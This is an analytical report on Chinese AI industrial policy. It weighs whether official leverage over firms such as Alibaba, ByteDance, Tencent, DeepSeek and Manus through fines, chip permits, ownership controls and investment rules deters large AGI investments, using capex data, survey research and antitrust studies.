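Manus built its product on other companies' models, so it was not trying to develop AGI. Its case still matters to AGI developers because, before committing to a company, investors and researchers consider how they could leave it.

American venture funding is now hard for Chinese AI firms to count on because the US and Chinese governments both restrict it. Chinese money has replaced some of it. DeepSeek completed its two rounds without an American venture fund leading either, and investors based mainly in China reportedly found $2 billion for Manus within months. A lab with a weaker reputation would have less choice of investors and would probably depend more on state-backed funds.

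Selling to a foreign company has also become much riskier, but this affects AGI bets less than smaller projects. Suppose investors give an agent start-up a 10% chance of listing at $10 billion and a 30% chance of selling to an American company for $2 billion, which gives it an expected value of $1.6 billion. If only Chinese buyers remain and they would pay half as much, the expected value falls 19%, to $1.3 billion. For an AGI lab with a 5% chance of becoming worth $100 billion and the same 30% chance of a $2 billion sale, it would fall only 5%, from $5.6 billion to $5.3 billion.

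The numbers are invented, but investors in an AGI lab generally hope for a huge success more than a modest sale, so they need a stock market listing to remain possible. Manus's reported plan to register in China and list in Hong Kong is the kind of exit that Chinese authorities still appear willing to allow.

The travel controls could help a lab keep researchers whom American companies might otherwise recruit, but they don't stop domestic rivals from hiring them. DeepSeek has lost senior staff to ByteDance and Tencent. The controls could also make it harder to attract Chinese scientists working abroad, who would have to consider whether they could leave again. The Next Web adds that the controls complicate international research collaboration, which has long been a strength of Chinese academic AI.

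Under the export proposal, a lab could still earn money abroad by selling access to its models, and it would get automatic licences to run its own data centres overseas or have its chips made there. American rules may still block some of these plans. But if an AGI bet succeeds, the resulting model will almost certainly rank among the world's top ten and become a restricted technology. Officials could then withdraw the lab's automatic licences if they feared that attackers would use the model against Chinese networks.

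## Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent: AI spending by the firms that were disciplined

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent can fund AI from their large existing businesses, so they need outside investors less than a start-up does. All three have also been subject to official discipline. The market regulator fined Alibaba in 2021, and state investors linked to the CAC hold 1% of a subsidiary of each company. If the platform crackdown left big private firms afraid of ambitious projects, that fear should be visible in these three companies' AI budgets.

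### Alibaba's 380 billion yuan

In February 2025, a week after Xi's meeting with Jack Ma and other business leaders, Alibaba pledged more than 380 billion yuan for AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. This was more than it had spent on them in the previous ten years, according to *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026).

That September Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was only a starting point and that the final goal was artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He wanted Alibaba to run one of only "five or six" supercomputing platforms in the world. The Reuters Breakingviews column *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* described the pursuit of AGI as common among American technology giants but rare in China, where DeepSeek was also pursuing it. Investors liked Wu's plans, and Alibaba's shares rose to their highest level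 in nearly four years.

Alibaba has recently spent faster than it promised. Its capital expenditure was 67.8 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026 and 50.5 billion in the third. Spread evenly over three years, the promised spending would have been about 63 billion every six months, so Alibaba spent nearly twice that. Part of the increase covered higher component prices and added no computing power. In August Alibaba raised HK$80 billion by selling new shares and said all of it would go to AI.

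On 19 November 2026, days after the United States tightened its chip restrictions, Wu told investors that Alibaba might lower its long-term computing target and its total investment plan. The target was 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, according to the Reuters report *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, counted just over 24 gigawatts in all of China, though some of Alibaba's planned capacity would be abroad. Wu still expected spending to peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028, so a cut would probably fall mostly on later years.

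Much of this spending is a commercial investment rather than a bet on AGI. Wu expects investments in AI computing to pay for themselves within three years. He also wants the cloud business to earn more than $100 billion from outside customers in 2030, with a profit margin of 20%. Alibaba's model lab and AI apps are closer to a bet on AGI, since together they lost 10.5 billion yuan in the third quarter on revenue of 4.4 billion. But some of that loss came from running the Qwen app for its users, and Alibaba does not report that cost separately from long-term research.

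### ByteDance and Tencent

ByteDance is not publicly listed, so most figures about its spending come from unnamed sources. By May 2026 it had reportedly raised its capital expenditure plan for the year by at least 25% (Feng, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, 2026). By August it was considering $70 billion, more than twice the 2025 total, and had discussed $100 billion for 2027 if business conditions stayed good, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 鞭牛士Bianews in *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026).

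Banks were willing to help pay for this spending. ByteDance set out to borrow $20 billion and raised $29.6 billion, as Dina (2026) reported in *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year*. In September, ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, said the company would put more resources into business customers as AI agents became useful to them, according to Yicai Global's *China’s ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature*.

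Tencent's spending rose later and more suddenly. Its capital expenditure was 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, more than six times as much as a year earlier, and 166.2 billion over nine months, up 179%, according to *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？* (李, 2026). Tencent also made about 86 billion yuan of advance payments for computing power, according to a calculation in *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (智东西, 2026). Capital expenditure understates Tencent's commitment to AI because the company included large payments of this kind in its operating cash flow, and because it excludes stakes in other labs, such as Tencent's stake in DeepSeek.

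Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new infrastructure was mainly for launching AI-native businesses, though it could also train new generations of models. One is WorkBuddy, a work assistant with more than 10 million daily users. Tencent told investors that its cash spending would stay near its peak through 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*. Two weeks later a source told Reuters that total spending would fall that year.

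### How the budgets compare with American ones

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected combined capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to company guidance collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) gave a similar figure and described it as nearly three times the level of two years earlier.

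The table compares the Chinese companies with Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, and Microsoft, which all run large cloud businesses.

| Company | Capital expenditure ÷ revenue | Share of revenue | 2026 total at that pace |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alibaba, April to September | 118.2 ÷ 540.5 billion yuan | 22% | $35 billion |
| Tencent, January to September | 166.2 ÷ 608.6 billion yuan | 27% | $33 billion |
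| ByteDance, reported plan for 2026 | $70 ÷ $240 billion | 29% | $70 billion |
| Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, guidance for 2026 | $590 ÷ $1,540–1,610 billion | 37–38% | $590 billion |

Two of the revenue figures are estimates. The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* gives the company's profit for the first half of 2026, and 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026) gives a profit margin of about 16.7%. Dividing the $20 billion profit by that margin gives revenue of about $120 billion, or $240 billion for the year if the second half is the same. For the American companies, the Reuters column cited forecasts that each would spend an average of $94 billion in 2025, or 21% of sales. That implies combined sales of about $1,340 billion, to which the table adds assumed growth of 15% to 20% for 2026.

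On these figures, the three Chinese companies would spend about $138 billion, just under a fifth of what the four American ones planned. ByteDance accounts for half of the $138 billion, and its plan is unconfirmed. The gap is much smaller relative to revenue. In 2026 the Chinese companies were spending about the same share of their revenue as the American companies had been expected to spend in 2025.

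The three Chinese companies spend about $450 billion less than Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, mostly because their businesses are smaller. Their combined annual revenue is roughly $520 billion. If they spent 37.5% of it, as the American companies do, they would spend $195 billion, which is still $395 billion less than the Americans. Greater willingness to spend would therefore close only about an eighth of the gap, although the crackdown may also have made the Chinese businesses smaller.

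Alibaba's capital expenditure was higher than Google's relative to operating cash flow. Alibaba's operations produced 15.7 billion yuan in the third quarter, according to Yicai's report, and its capital expenditure was 3.2 times that. Google spent $51.4 billion and had negative free cash flow of $9.1 billion, so its operations must have produced about $42.3 billion, for a ratio of 1.2. Tencent's advance payments distort its ratio for the quarter. If all 86 billion yuan of those payments reduced its operating cash flow, its capital expenditure was about 0.9 times what that cash flow would have been without them.

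### The argument that the crackdown keeps budgets slim

The Reuters column appeared the month after Wu's September 2025 speech, when Chinese budgets were much smaller. Morningstar analysts then expected Alibaba's capital expenditure to average about 15% of revenue over three years, and Tencent planned to spend a percentage in the "low teens". According to the column, China risked spending too little to make breakthroughs at the frontier.

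Its political explanation is that Chinese policymakers wanted to lead in AI but also warned companies against "disorderly competition" and a "follow-the-crowd" approach, hoping to avoid the excess capacity that had built up in solar panels and electric vehicles. On this account, Alibaba, Tencent and other firms "bruised" by the crackdown were likely to obey, turning existing AI into products for factories, schools and hospitals rather than spending larger sums on more capable models.

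The first step is plausible. A warning about disorderly competition would remind any platform company of the "disorderly expansion of capital", a phrase from the crackdown. It would also leave companies unsure how much investment is too much, so a cautious one might stay well below the limit.

Later spending has weakened the second step. If fear of disobeying the warnings held these firms back in 2025, it did not do so for long. Alibaba spent $17.6 billion in six months of 2026, a quarter of what Morningstar had expected it to spend over three years. Tencent roughly doubled the share of revenue it planned to spend, and ByteDance considered more than doubling its budget.

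Differences between the companies also fit the theory poorly. Alibaba received the record antitrust fine and lost the listing of its affiliate Ant, yet in 2025 it had the most ambitious AI plans of the three. A state director at a ByteDance subsidiary has a say in its investment plans, yet ByteDance reportedly planned to spend the most in 2026.

Obedience could even have increased spending, since a company anxious to please officials might see a large AI budget as a safe way to do it. Alibaba made its pledge soon after Xi publicly reassured private business leaders, and national policy favoured AI. But this motive can't be distinguished from the commercial one by timing alone, because DeepSeek's R1 had come out a month earlier and demand for cloud services was growing.

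None of this rules out a smaller effect. No one knows what Alibaba or Tencent would have spent without the crackdown, and their executives might still avoid gambles as large as those of OpenAI, which had signed deals worth about $1 trillion. But the column gives much more weight to commercial causes and says only that China's conflicting goals "may be" holding spending back.

### Chip controls, profits, valuations and prices

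American chip controls are the best-evidenced limit on spending in late 2026. Chinese companies had got around earlier restrictions by renting advanced chips in foreign data centres. Chan cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that these rentals could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. In November 2026 the United States restricted them. Within days, Wu raised the possibility of a smaller investment plan. Lau said the rule "sets everyone back in China", and three sources told Reuters that AI investment by Chinese cloud companies would slow.

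Chip controls do not always reduce spending. A company that has to use weaker chips needs more of them for the same work, and scarce chips cost more. The controls could therefore raise a company's spending while reducing the computing power it gets, as long as it can still buy suitable chips.

Weak profits have not stopped Alibaba and ByteDance from spending more on AI. Alibaba's net income fell 76% in the second quarter of 2026 while its capital expenditure rose 75%, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026). ByteDance's profit also fell slightly in the first half of the year as it increased its AI investment. Both companies evidently accepted lower profits for a time, but they cannot do so forever, and Alibaba's finance chief has promised to return to positive free cash flow as soon as possible.

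Low margins could matter more in the long run. The Reuters column cited forecasts that Alibaba's cloud business would have an operating margin of 9.2% in 2027, less than a quarter of the margin at Amazon's cloud unit. Alibaba's cloud margin had reached 14.5% by the third quarter of 2026, so the forecast was too pessimistic. Chinese businesses had also been slow to buy cloud services, and China made up only about a tenth of global cloud sales.

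A lower share price relative to earnings makes it more expensive to raise money by selling shares. In autumn 2025 Alibaba traded at less than 20 times its expected annual earnings, against an average of 27 for the large American cloud companies. A company that sells $10 billion of new shares at 20 times earnings gives the buyers a claim on $500 million of annual earnings, over a third more than the roughly $370 million it would give up at 27 times. Alibaba sold its HK$80 billion of shares anyway. ByteDance, which has no listed shares, borrowed instead.

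Cheap models reduce what each unit of computing power can earn. In May 2024 Alibaba cut the price of its Qwen-Long model by 97% to 0.0005 yuan per thousand tokens, the pieces of text that models process. That is about $0.07 per million tokens, which the column compared with an average of $5.63 for OpenAI's GPT-5, though the comparison is rough because the models differ in age and quality. Low prices also attract users, and Alibaba's AI-related cloud revenue has at least doubled year on year for 13 straight quarters. A company in this market might reasonably build many data centres to meet demand but hesitate to fund a huge training run, because rivals would quickly push down the price of the resulting model.

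Together these causes account for most of what the crackdown theory is meant to explain. China's smaller market and low prices help explain why total spending is so far below American levels. The November rules explain the sudden doubts about 2027 better than any known official warning does.

### Official limits on Nvidia chips

Chinese officials have had a clearer effect on which chips the companies buy. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. A month earlier the newspaper had reported that officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek ran into repeated technical problems and went back to Nvidia chips for training, while still trying to use Huawei's for inference, or running a finished model.

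By July 2026 a shortage of computing power had led officials to relent. They told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). Each company had to state how many chips it wanted and why. The total under discussion was below 200,000, less than half of what the companies had requested, according to *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026).

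The permission allowed companies to use the H200s only to train models and required them to use Chinese chips for inference, according to 권 (2026), *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진*. This gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market in inference, where their products are easier to use. It also directed scarce foreign chips towards developing new models, so discouraging frontier research was probably not officials' main aim. Analysts cited in Feng (2026), *Game-changer?*, saw the decision as a temporary remedy for a training bottleneck, with self-sufficiency still the long-term goal.

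ByteDance and Tencent received only 10,000 H200s each in the first deliveries, according to a Financial Times report cited in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* (Moon, 2026). American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

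By November Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 to China, so import permits from Chinese officials were of little use. The companies were already revising their 2027 budgets. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and was considering moving as much as half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia equipment to Chinese suppliers, of which Huawei would remain the largest. Alibaba planned to spend more on its own chip unit, T-Head, and ByteDance planned to spend more on its own designs and on chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese supplier.

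Official pressure does not explain all of this. The four people who described the plans to Reuters linked them to the American restrictions. By May, ByteDance had started giving Chinese chips a larger share of its budget, both to reduce geopolitical risk and to "heed Beijing's call", in the words of the South China Morning Post. Its total budget was also rising, so officials seem to have influenced what ByteDance bought much more than how much it spent.

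### Why a chip limit matters more than a fine

A fine takes money that a company could have spent on AI, but the company can still borrow, sell shares or cut other spending. Alibaba's 2021 fine was 18.2 billion yuan, less than its average monthly capital expenditure in mid-2026.

If officials limit the number of chips, extra money may not help. The computing power available for training a model depends on how many chips a company has, how fast they work and how long it runs them. Suppose ByteDance wanted to use 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for large models in the proposed export controls, and had only its 10,000 newly delivered H200s. At the speed assumed earlier for DeepSeek's chips, the calculation would be:

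10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 25 million seconds, or about 289 days

With 100,000 chips the same run would take about 29 days. In practice ByteDance has other chips, and it could make up some of the difference with Chinese chips or more efficient methods. But a developer that waits nine months for each attempt learns much more slowly than one that waits a month, and its model may be out of date by the time training ends.

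The first effects of the American rules show how quickly such a shortage slows AI development. Reuters reported that the start-up Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot warned that without foreign computing power, the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. A Chinese ban on buying or renting the same chips would have a similar effect, whatever its purpose.

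Chip permits also give officials information before a project starts. A company that must explain why it needs 50,000 chips reveals roughly how large a model it plans to train. Officials could then approve fewer chips or favour a rival they trust more. Regulators usually impose fines later, when the company may already have trained the model.

The lever is weaker against a company that can make its own chips, but all three design chips and rely on other companies to manufacture them. The new American rules have made it harder for Chinese designers to use TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea, while China's leading chip manufacturer, the state-linked SMIC, has faced limits on expanding its output. AsiaOne's sources said domestic production could not keep up with demand. If the shortage continues, officials could influence AI developers by affecting whose chips SMIC makes first. There is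 no public evidence that they have done so for any of the three.

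## Whether this leverage deters large AGI bets: the cases compared

The last column of this table describes what each company did with AI after officials acted, but the officials' actions did not always cause it.

| Company | What prompted action | Main tool | What the company lost | AI ambition afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Risky joint loans and Jack Ma's speech | Suspended listing, then rectification | A $34.5 billion share sale and a 7.1 billion yuan penalty | Grew, mostly in applications |
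| Alibaba | Exclusive deals with merchants | Antitrust fine | 18.2 billion yuan | Grew, with a 380 billion yuan plan and superintelligence as a stated goal |
| Didi | A New York listing that the CAC had reportedly asked it to delay | Data-security review and app removals | An 8 billion yuan fine, its New York listing and about $20 billion in market value within days | Unclear; it reportedly lost a mapping licence that its self-driving unit needed |
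| ByteDance | Its need for content licences | Golden share | A board seat and some content powers at one subsidiary | Grew, to the largest reported budget in China |
| Tencent | Not public | Golden share | 1% of one subsidiary, with unknown rights | Grew, mainly in 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Probably the success of R1 | Travel controls and screening of investors | Its staff's freedom to travel | Grew, with 156 billion yuan in new funding |
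| Manus | Its sale to Meta | Security review and a reported exit ban | Its American owner | Moved back to Chinese investors |

None of these companies has publicly abandoned a large AI project because of official action. Didi comes closest, though the evidence that it lost its licence comes from media reports. But ChatGPT came out after most of the penalties, and technology companies worldwide then raised their AI budgets, which could hide a deterrent effect. A company that spent 380 billion yuan but would have spent 500 billion without the crackdown would still count as "grew".

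Some observers conclude from this history that the party-state's leverage deters large independent bets. Others think officials give way when growth or technology is at stake. A third group thinks officials let firms pursue ambitious projects but decide who may own, fund and export the results.

### The case for deterrence

In *DeepSeek’s success masks China’s weakening innovation model*, Groenewegen-Lau argues that China is turning away from the private-led system that produced Alibaba and ByteDance. By 2024, China was producing about two new "unicorns" (start-ups worth at least $1 billion) a month, 40% of the American rate. When Xi Jinping asked that year why there were fewer unicorns, people online replied, "because of you, Chairman". On this account, DeepSeek is an exception because its founder's hedge fund paid for its early work.

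Fear of officials could deter AGI bets more than other projects. Suppose investors give a lab a 5% chance of becoming worth $100 billion and a 95% chance of failing, for an expected value of $5 billion. If they also see a 50% chance that officials would respond to its success with controls that cut its value to $20 billion, the expected value falls to $3 billion. A start-up with an even chance of reaching $1 billion would probably attract no such attention, so its expected value would stay the same. The average start-up could therefore do well while investors avoided the largest bets.

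Official favour does little to reassure such investors. In early 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk staged a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" on whether China was racing to build AGI. The Skeptic recalled that Premier Li Keqiang invited Jack Ma to exclusive meetings in 2013 and praised Alibaba for creating jobs, but regulators stopped Ant's share sale seven years later.

This fear does not appear to be strong. If it were, the companies that officials punished most should have become the most cautious about AI, and investors should have marked down the most ambitious labs. Instead, Alibaba set out the boldest plans of the three large platform companies, and DeepSeek's October investors valued it at more than $90 billion. The Skeptic had pointed out that no major Chinese AI start-up except DeepSeek was worth more than $3.3 billion, but the 2026 funding rounds have made that argument out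 of date.

The theory is harder to reject for bets that officials dislike. Alibaba and DeepSeek pursued aims that national policy favoured. None of the companies in the table made a large AI investment against official wishes, possibly because founders avoid such projects from the start.

### The case that officials give way

The Carnegie Endowment and Angela Zhang both expect officials to go easier on technology firms when the economy or Chinese technology is weak, although they disagree about what ends the lenient periods. The strongest version of this view is that the party-state needs its best AI companies too much to hold them back for long. A founder who believes this can invest heavily and expect any obstacle to be temporary.

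Officials have eased or moderated restrictions on AI companies several times. The CAC softened its generative AI rules in 2023. In July 2026, when computing power was short, officials agreed to let companies buy some Nvidia H200 chips. The export controls that ministries proposed that October were milder than the limits they had discussed in the summer.

Economic and technological pressure cannot have changed enough between April and July 2026 to explain why officials tightened control over ownership and then eased control over chips. Growth was slow and chips were already scarce in April, when the NDRC ordered the reversal of the Manus sale and officials reportedly told leading AI companies not to take American money without clearance.

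Officials did not fully meet companies' requests for chips either. Kyle Chan's *Does China care about AGI?* (February 2026) argued that a government racing to build AGI would have rushed to import as many H200s as possible. Officials considered allowing far fewer than companies had requested. They were also protecting demand for Chinese chips, and accepted that AI development would be slower as a result.

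Officials have therefore been most flexible about rules that slow research or sales, and much less willing to compromise on foreign ownership and the movement of staff.

### The case for gatekeeping

Yu calls the Chinese approach "managed pluralism". The state plans the energy supply, data centres, chips and researcher training that AI needs, and then invites companies to compete. Zhang says in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* that private entrepreneurs own most of China's innovative technology companies, which preserves their drive, but that the state has built control into every stage. On this view, officials want ambitious companies as long as they can control the results.

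In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025), a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, argues that AGI has moved from a distant research aim to an explicit policy goal. The state builds computing centres and sets standards, and it expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into widely used products. If Johnson is right, officials might want these companies to make large AGI bets, because frightening them away from AGI would undermine the state's own strategy.

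Part of the disagreement is about language. The Chinese term that Johnson translates as AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that can do many different tasks. Kyle Chan notes that the "AI+" plan of August 2025, which is central to Johnson's case, never refers directly to AGI. ChinaTalk's Skeptic added that the industry ministry's projects under an "AGI" heading aimed for data centres with only 1,024 chips. DeepSeek had many times that number. Chan's reading is more convincing, because most of what Johnson cites could equally be support for useful, general-purpose AI.

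Private companies seem free to pursue AGI whether Johnson or Chan is right. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba have all talked about it in public, and MiniMax's founder was invited to a meeting with Premier Li Qiang weeks after the company listed in Hong Kong. These companies can expect the state's help with an AGI bet if Johnson is right, but will have to find most of the money themselves if Chan is.

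If officials act as gatekeepers, they should step in when a company sells itself, lists abroad, takes foreign money or risks losing staff to another country, and otherwise leave its research plans alone. This fits the treatment of Manus and DeepSeek well, and much of the Didi case. It fits the rest of the crackdown less well, which dealt largely with merchants, consumer loans and online content.

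Ambition and funding are also less separate than the theory implies. A lab that cannot take American money or sell itself abroad may have to plan a smaller model. DeepSeek had enough willing investors to avoid this problem, but a new lab might not. Limits on Nvidia chips affect research even more directly.

### Investment after the platform antitrust rules

All the companies in the table were large or famous. Research on smaller companies better shows how the crackdown affected people deciding whether to start or fund one.

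*Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition* (Rong, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) compares investment in 168 industries over the twelve months before and after 7 February 2021, when China adopted antitrust guidelines for platform companies. Six platform companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, already had a strong presence in 41 of these industries, such as payments, games and online video. The other 127 served as a comparison group. The study excludes the six companies' own investments to measure how other investors reacted.

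The 2023 working paper gives these averages for each industry:

| Monthly average per industry | Before | After | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Investments, 41 exposed industries | 3.43 | 3.08 | −0.35 |
| Investments, 127 other industries | 3.84 | 5.18 | +1.34 |
| New companies, 41 exposed industries | 5.91 | 2.90 | −3.01 |
| New companies, 127 other industries | 5.84 | 3.93 | −1.91 |

Investment in the exposed industries fell slightly, but the fall was not statistically significant. The gap between them and the other industries arose mainly because investment grew in the others. In *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, a summary of the later journal article, Rong and colleagues put the relative fall at 22.66% for investments and 17.37% for new companies. Seed funding and other early rounds fell most.

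Rong and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about what regulators would allow, and found no sign that investors had moved their money abroad. Some money may have moved to other Chinese industries, though, which would make the measured effect larger than the loss to the economy. For example, if each of the 41 exposed industries lost one investment a month to the 127 comparison industries, each comparison industry would gain about 0.32. The measured gap would be 1.32 investments a month, but the country as a whole would have lost none.

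The monthly results also cast some doubt on the idea that what happened to Jack Ma frightened investors. Regulators stopped Ant's listing in November 2020, three months before the guidelines. The working paper found no significant relative fall in investment in the exposed industries that November, December or January, although these industries included payments and financial services. A clear gap appeared in February, when the guidelines came out. The monthly estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect from the Ant case, but investors seem to have reacted more to sector-wide rules than to the punishment of one company.

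Share prices support the same conclusion. *Impact of Antitrust Regulations on Firm Market Value* (2025) found that stock markets reacted more strongly to Chinese antitrust legislation than to European or American legislation. This suggests investors expected the Chinese authority to have more discretion in enforcement.

These findings may not fully apply to AI. The start-up study covers only short-term effects and ends in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT came out. Its main sample left out 16 industries that the state had consistently supported under "Made in China 2025", an industrial plan that covers new information technology and robots. Including them reduced the working paper's estimate for investment only slightly, from 26.7% to 23.9%, but the lower figure is still an average across many industries.

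New founders in the exposed industries also moved away from business models that resembled the large platforms. An AI lab in 2021 did not look much like a shopping site or a ride-hailing app, so it might have benefited if investors were looking for something different. The study is good evidence that the crackdown discouraged the kinds of business it targeted, but much weaker evidence that the crackdown discouraged AGI bets.

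### How fund managers see state investors

Private money has since become scarcer, and many start-ups now depend on funds with state backing. Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2023), in *Investing with the Government*, tested whether the managers of Chinese venture capital and private equity funds wanted such backing. In late 2019 they surveyed 688 managers, who together controlled nearly $1 trillion.

Each manager rated 20 invented investors from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly varied the investors' size, location, government ties and other features to measure the effect of each one separately. The managers had a reason to answer honestly because the data company Zero2IPO promised to use their ratings to introduce them to real investors.

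Government ties lowered an investor's rating by 0.114 points, from an average of about 6.4. Investors that had already put at least 1 billion yuan into funds were rated 0.147 points higher, so government ties offset about three-quarters of the appeal of being a very large investor. Colonnelli and colleagues calculated that the average manager would give up nearly $70 million in potential investment to avoid government ties.

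Ties to the central government lowered ratings by 0.327 points, almost three times the average reduction. Ties to a local government had no clear effect, perhaps because local officials can help young companies with approvals and taxes. Only private managers disliked government ties, and the best-performing ones disliked them most. In follow-up surveys, managers complained mainly of political interference in their investment decisions.

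In a parallel survey, however, 312 investors rated funds that already had state investors 0.652 points higher, a larger effect than any other feature tested. A manager might therefore dislike having the state as an investor but still want its capital because it helps attract more money.

*The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, based on more than 400,000 investments, also links state money to more private investment. After a 2014 reform, cities that had relied more on subsidies expanded their government venture capital, and private venture investment there rose too. But government funds preferred manufacturing and more mature companies, and neither preference helps a new AI lab with no revenue that wants to train a very large model.

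The survey of fund managers cannot measure the effect of the crackdown, because it took place a year before the crackdown. Its respondents were also choosing investors for their funds, whereas a founder chooses shareholders for a company. A summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, *Do China's Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?*, suggested that state-linked investors might be unable to attract the best firms. DeepSeek later accepted billions of yuan from such investors, but most of them got no voting rights. These terms removed much of the interference that the fund managers had complained about, but few other start-ups could demand them.

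### The disputed collapse in start-ups

In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that the number of companies founded in China had fallen from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023, based on figures from the data company IT Juzi (cited in Jason Ma, 2024, *China’s startup scene is dead as investors pull out*). A fall of 98% would be striking evidence of deterrence.

IT Juzi's founder, Wen Feixiang, rejected this use of the data, saying that the database includes only selected companies and often adds new ones late (Xu 2024, *Insiders Deny Report of 98% Dive in Chinese Startups Last Year*). The founder of another data company, Rhino Data, counted about 10 million new companies in 2023, up from 6.8 million in 2018, but very few new businesses are technology start-ups. Rhino Data's count of companies that received private equity investment is more relevant here, and it fell by 36% over the same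 period, to 12,666.

The study of antitrust rules gives another reason to distrust the 98% figure. For the same two years, Rong and colleagues found 7,484 new companies in IT Juzi's database and 19,196 in a rival one. Missing companies are less of a problem for their own results, because the gaps would probably have similar effects on industries exposed to the rules and on others. The economics blog Marginal Revolution (2024) argued that government money had produced far too many start-ups, so the fall was bad but not as bad as it sounded.

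The decline in venture capital is better established. Groenewegen-Lau cites a fall of 32% in 2024, to $33 billion, less than a fifth of the American total. But the crackdown was only one of several causes. Fundraising by yuan funds peaked at nearly $125 billion in 2017, three years before the crackdown began. Wang, in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, also blames China's 2018 asset-management rules, American threats to delist Chinese companies, and American limits on investment in Chinese AI. Foreign investors took part in deals worth 54.8% of the Chinese market in 2018, but about 20% in 2023.

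Wang describes a more direct deterrent for founders. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private equity deals include a redemption clause, which requires the company to buy back an investor's shares with interest if it misses a target, such as a deadline for listing. In about two-thirds of cases, the founder is personally liable. At 8% interest, a lab that raised 1 billion yuan would owe almost 1.5 billion after five years. Founders who cannot pay may be put on a national blacklist of debtors.

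State funds have contributed to this pressure, because their managers may have to explain to officials why they lost public money. This could discourage an AGI bet more than the memory of Alibaba's fine does, but it comes from officials' worry about failure and has little to do with wariness of powerful companies. The deterrence theory is that founders fear what will happen if they succeed.

Money has also returned to the industries that the state favours, but investors have spread it across many companies. Chinese start-ups making robots and other "embodied" AI raised about 50 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, across 610 funding rounds. DeepSeek raised as much in its June 2026 round alone. Funding hundreds of similar companies can develop an industry quickly, as it did with electric cars in China, but an AGI bet needs a great deal of money in one company.

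### Chips, missing founders and untested power

The chip shortage makes it hard to tell how willing Chinese companies are to bet on AGI. In the ChinaTalk debate, the Believer said that Chinese companies would build clusters of 100,000 chips if they could get them. The Skeptic replied that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but had scattered them across many small ones because no one believed in AGI enough to bring them together.

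Events in 2026 favour the Believer. Companies asked for more H200s than Chinese officials were considering, and the United States then tightened its own limits. By then at least, the largest companies wanted more computing power than the two governments would allow. But they wanted some of it to serve customers, so we cannot tell from their requests how much they would have spent on AGI.

Researchers who decide against founding a lab leave even less evidence. Suppose 20 researchers consider starting an AGI lab, and 15 decide against it because they fear losing control of the company or being unable to travel. The other five may all raise money and announce ambitious plans. A table of those five labs would suggest that official leverage had no effect, although it had deterred three-quarters of the potential founders. Interviews with researchers who stayed at large companies or remained abroad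 would provide more evidence about deterrence than another study of DeepSeek.

It is also unclear how much power the Party would tolerate in a private AI lab. Ant and Alibaba had become central to consumer credit and online shopping before regulators acted against them. DeepSeek is famous and highly valued, but few people or businesses would be in serious trouble if it closed.

Official warnings about AI have so far focused on other dangers. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six main risks, including a threat to the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). According to *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (Business Standard, 2026), Chen was concerned about hostile uses of AI. The government also rejected American calls to slow development, so it evidently did not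 see holding back its own labs as the answer.

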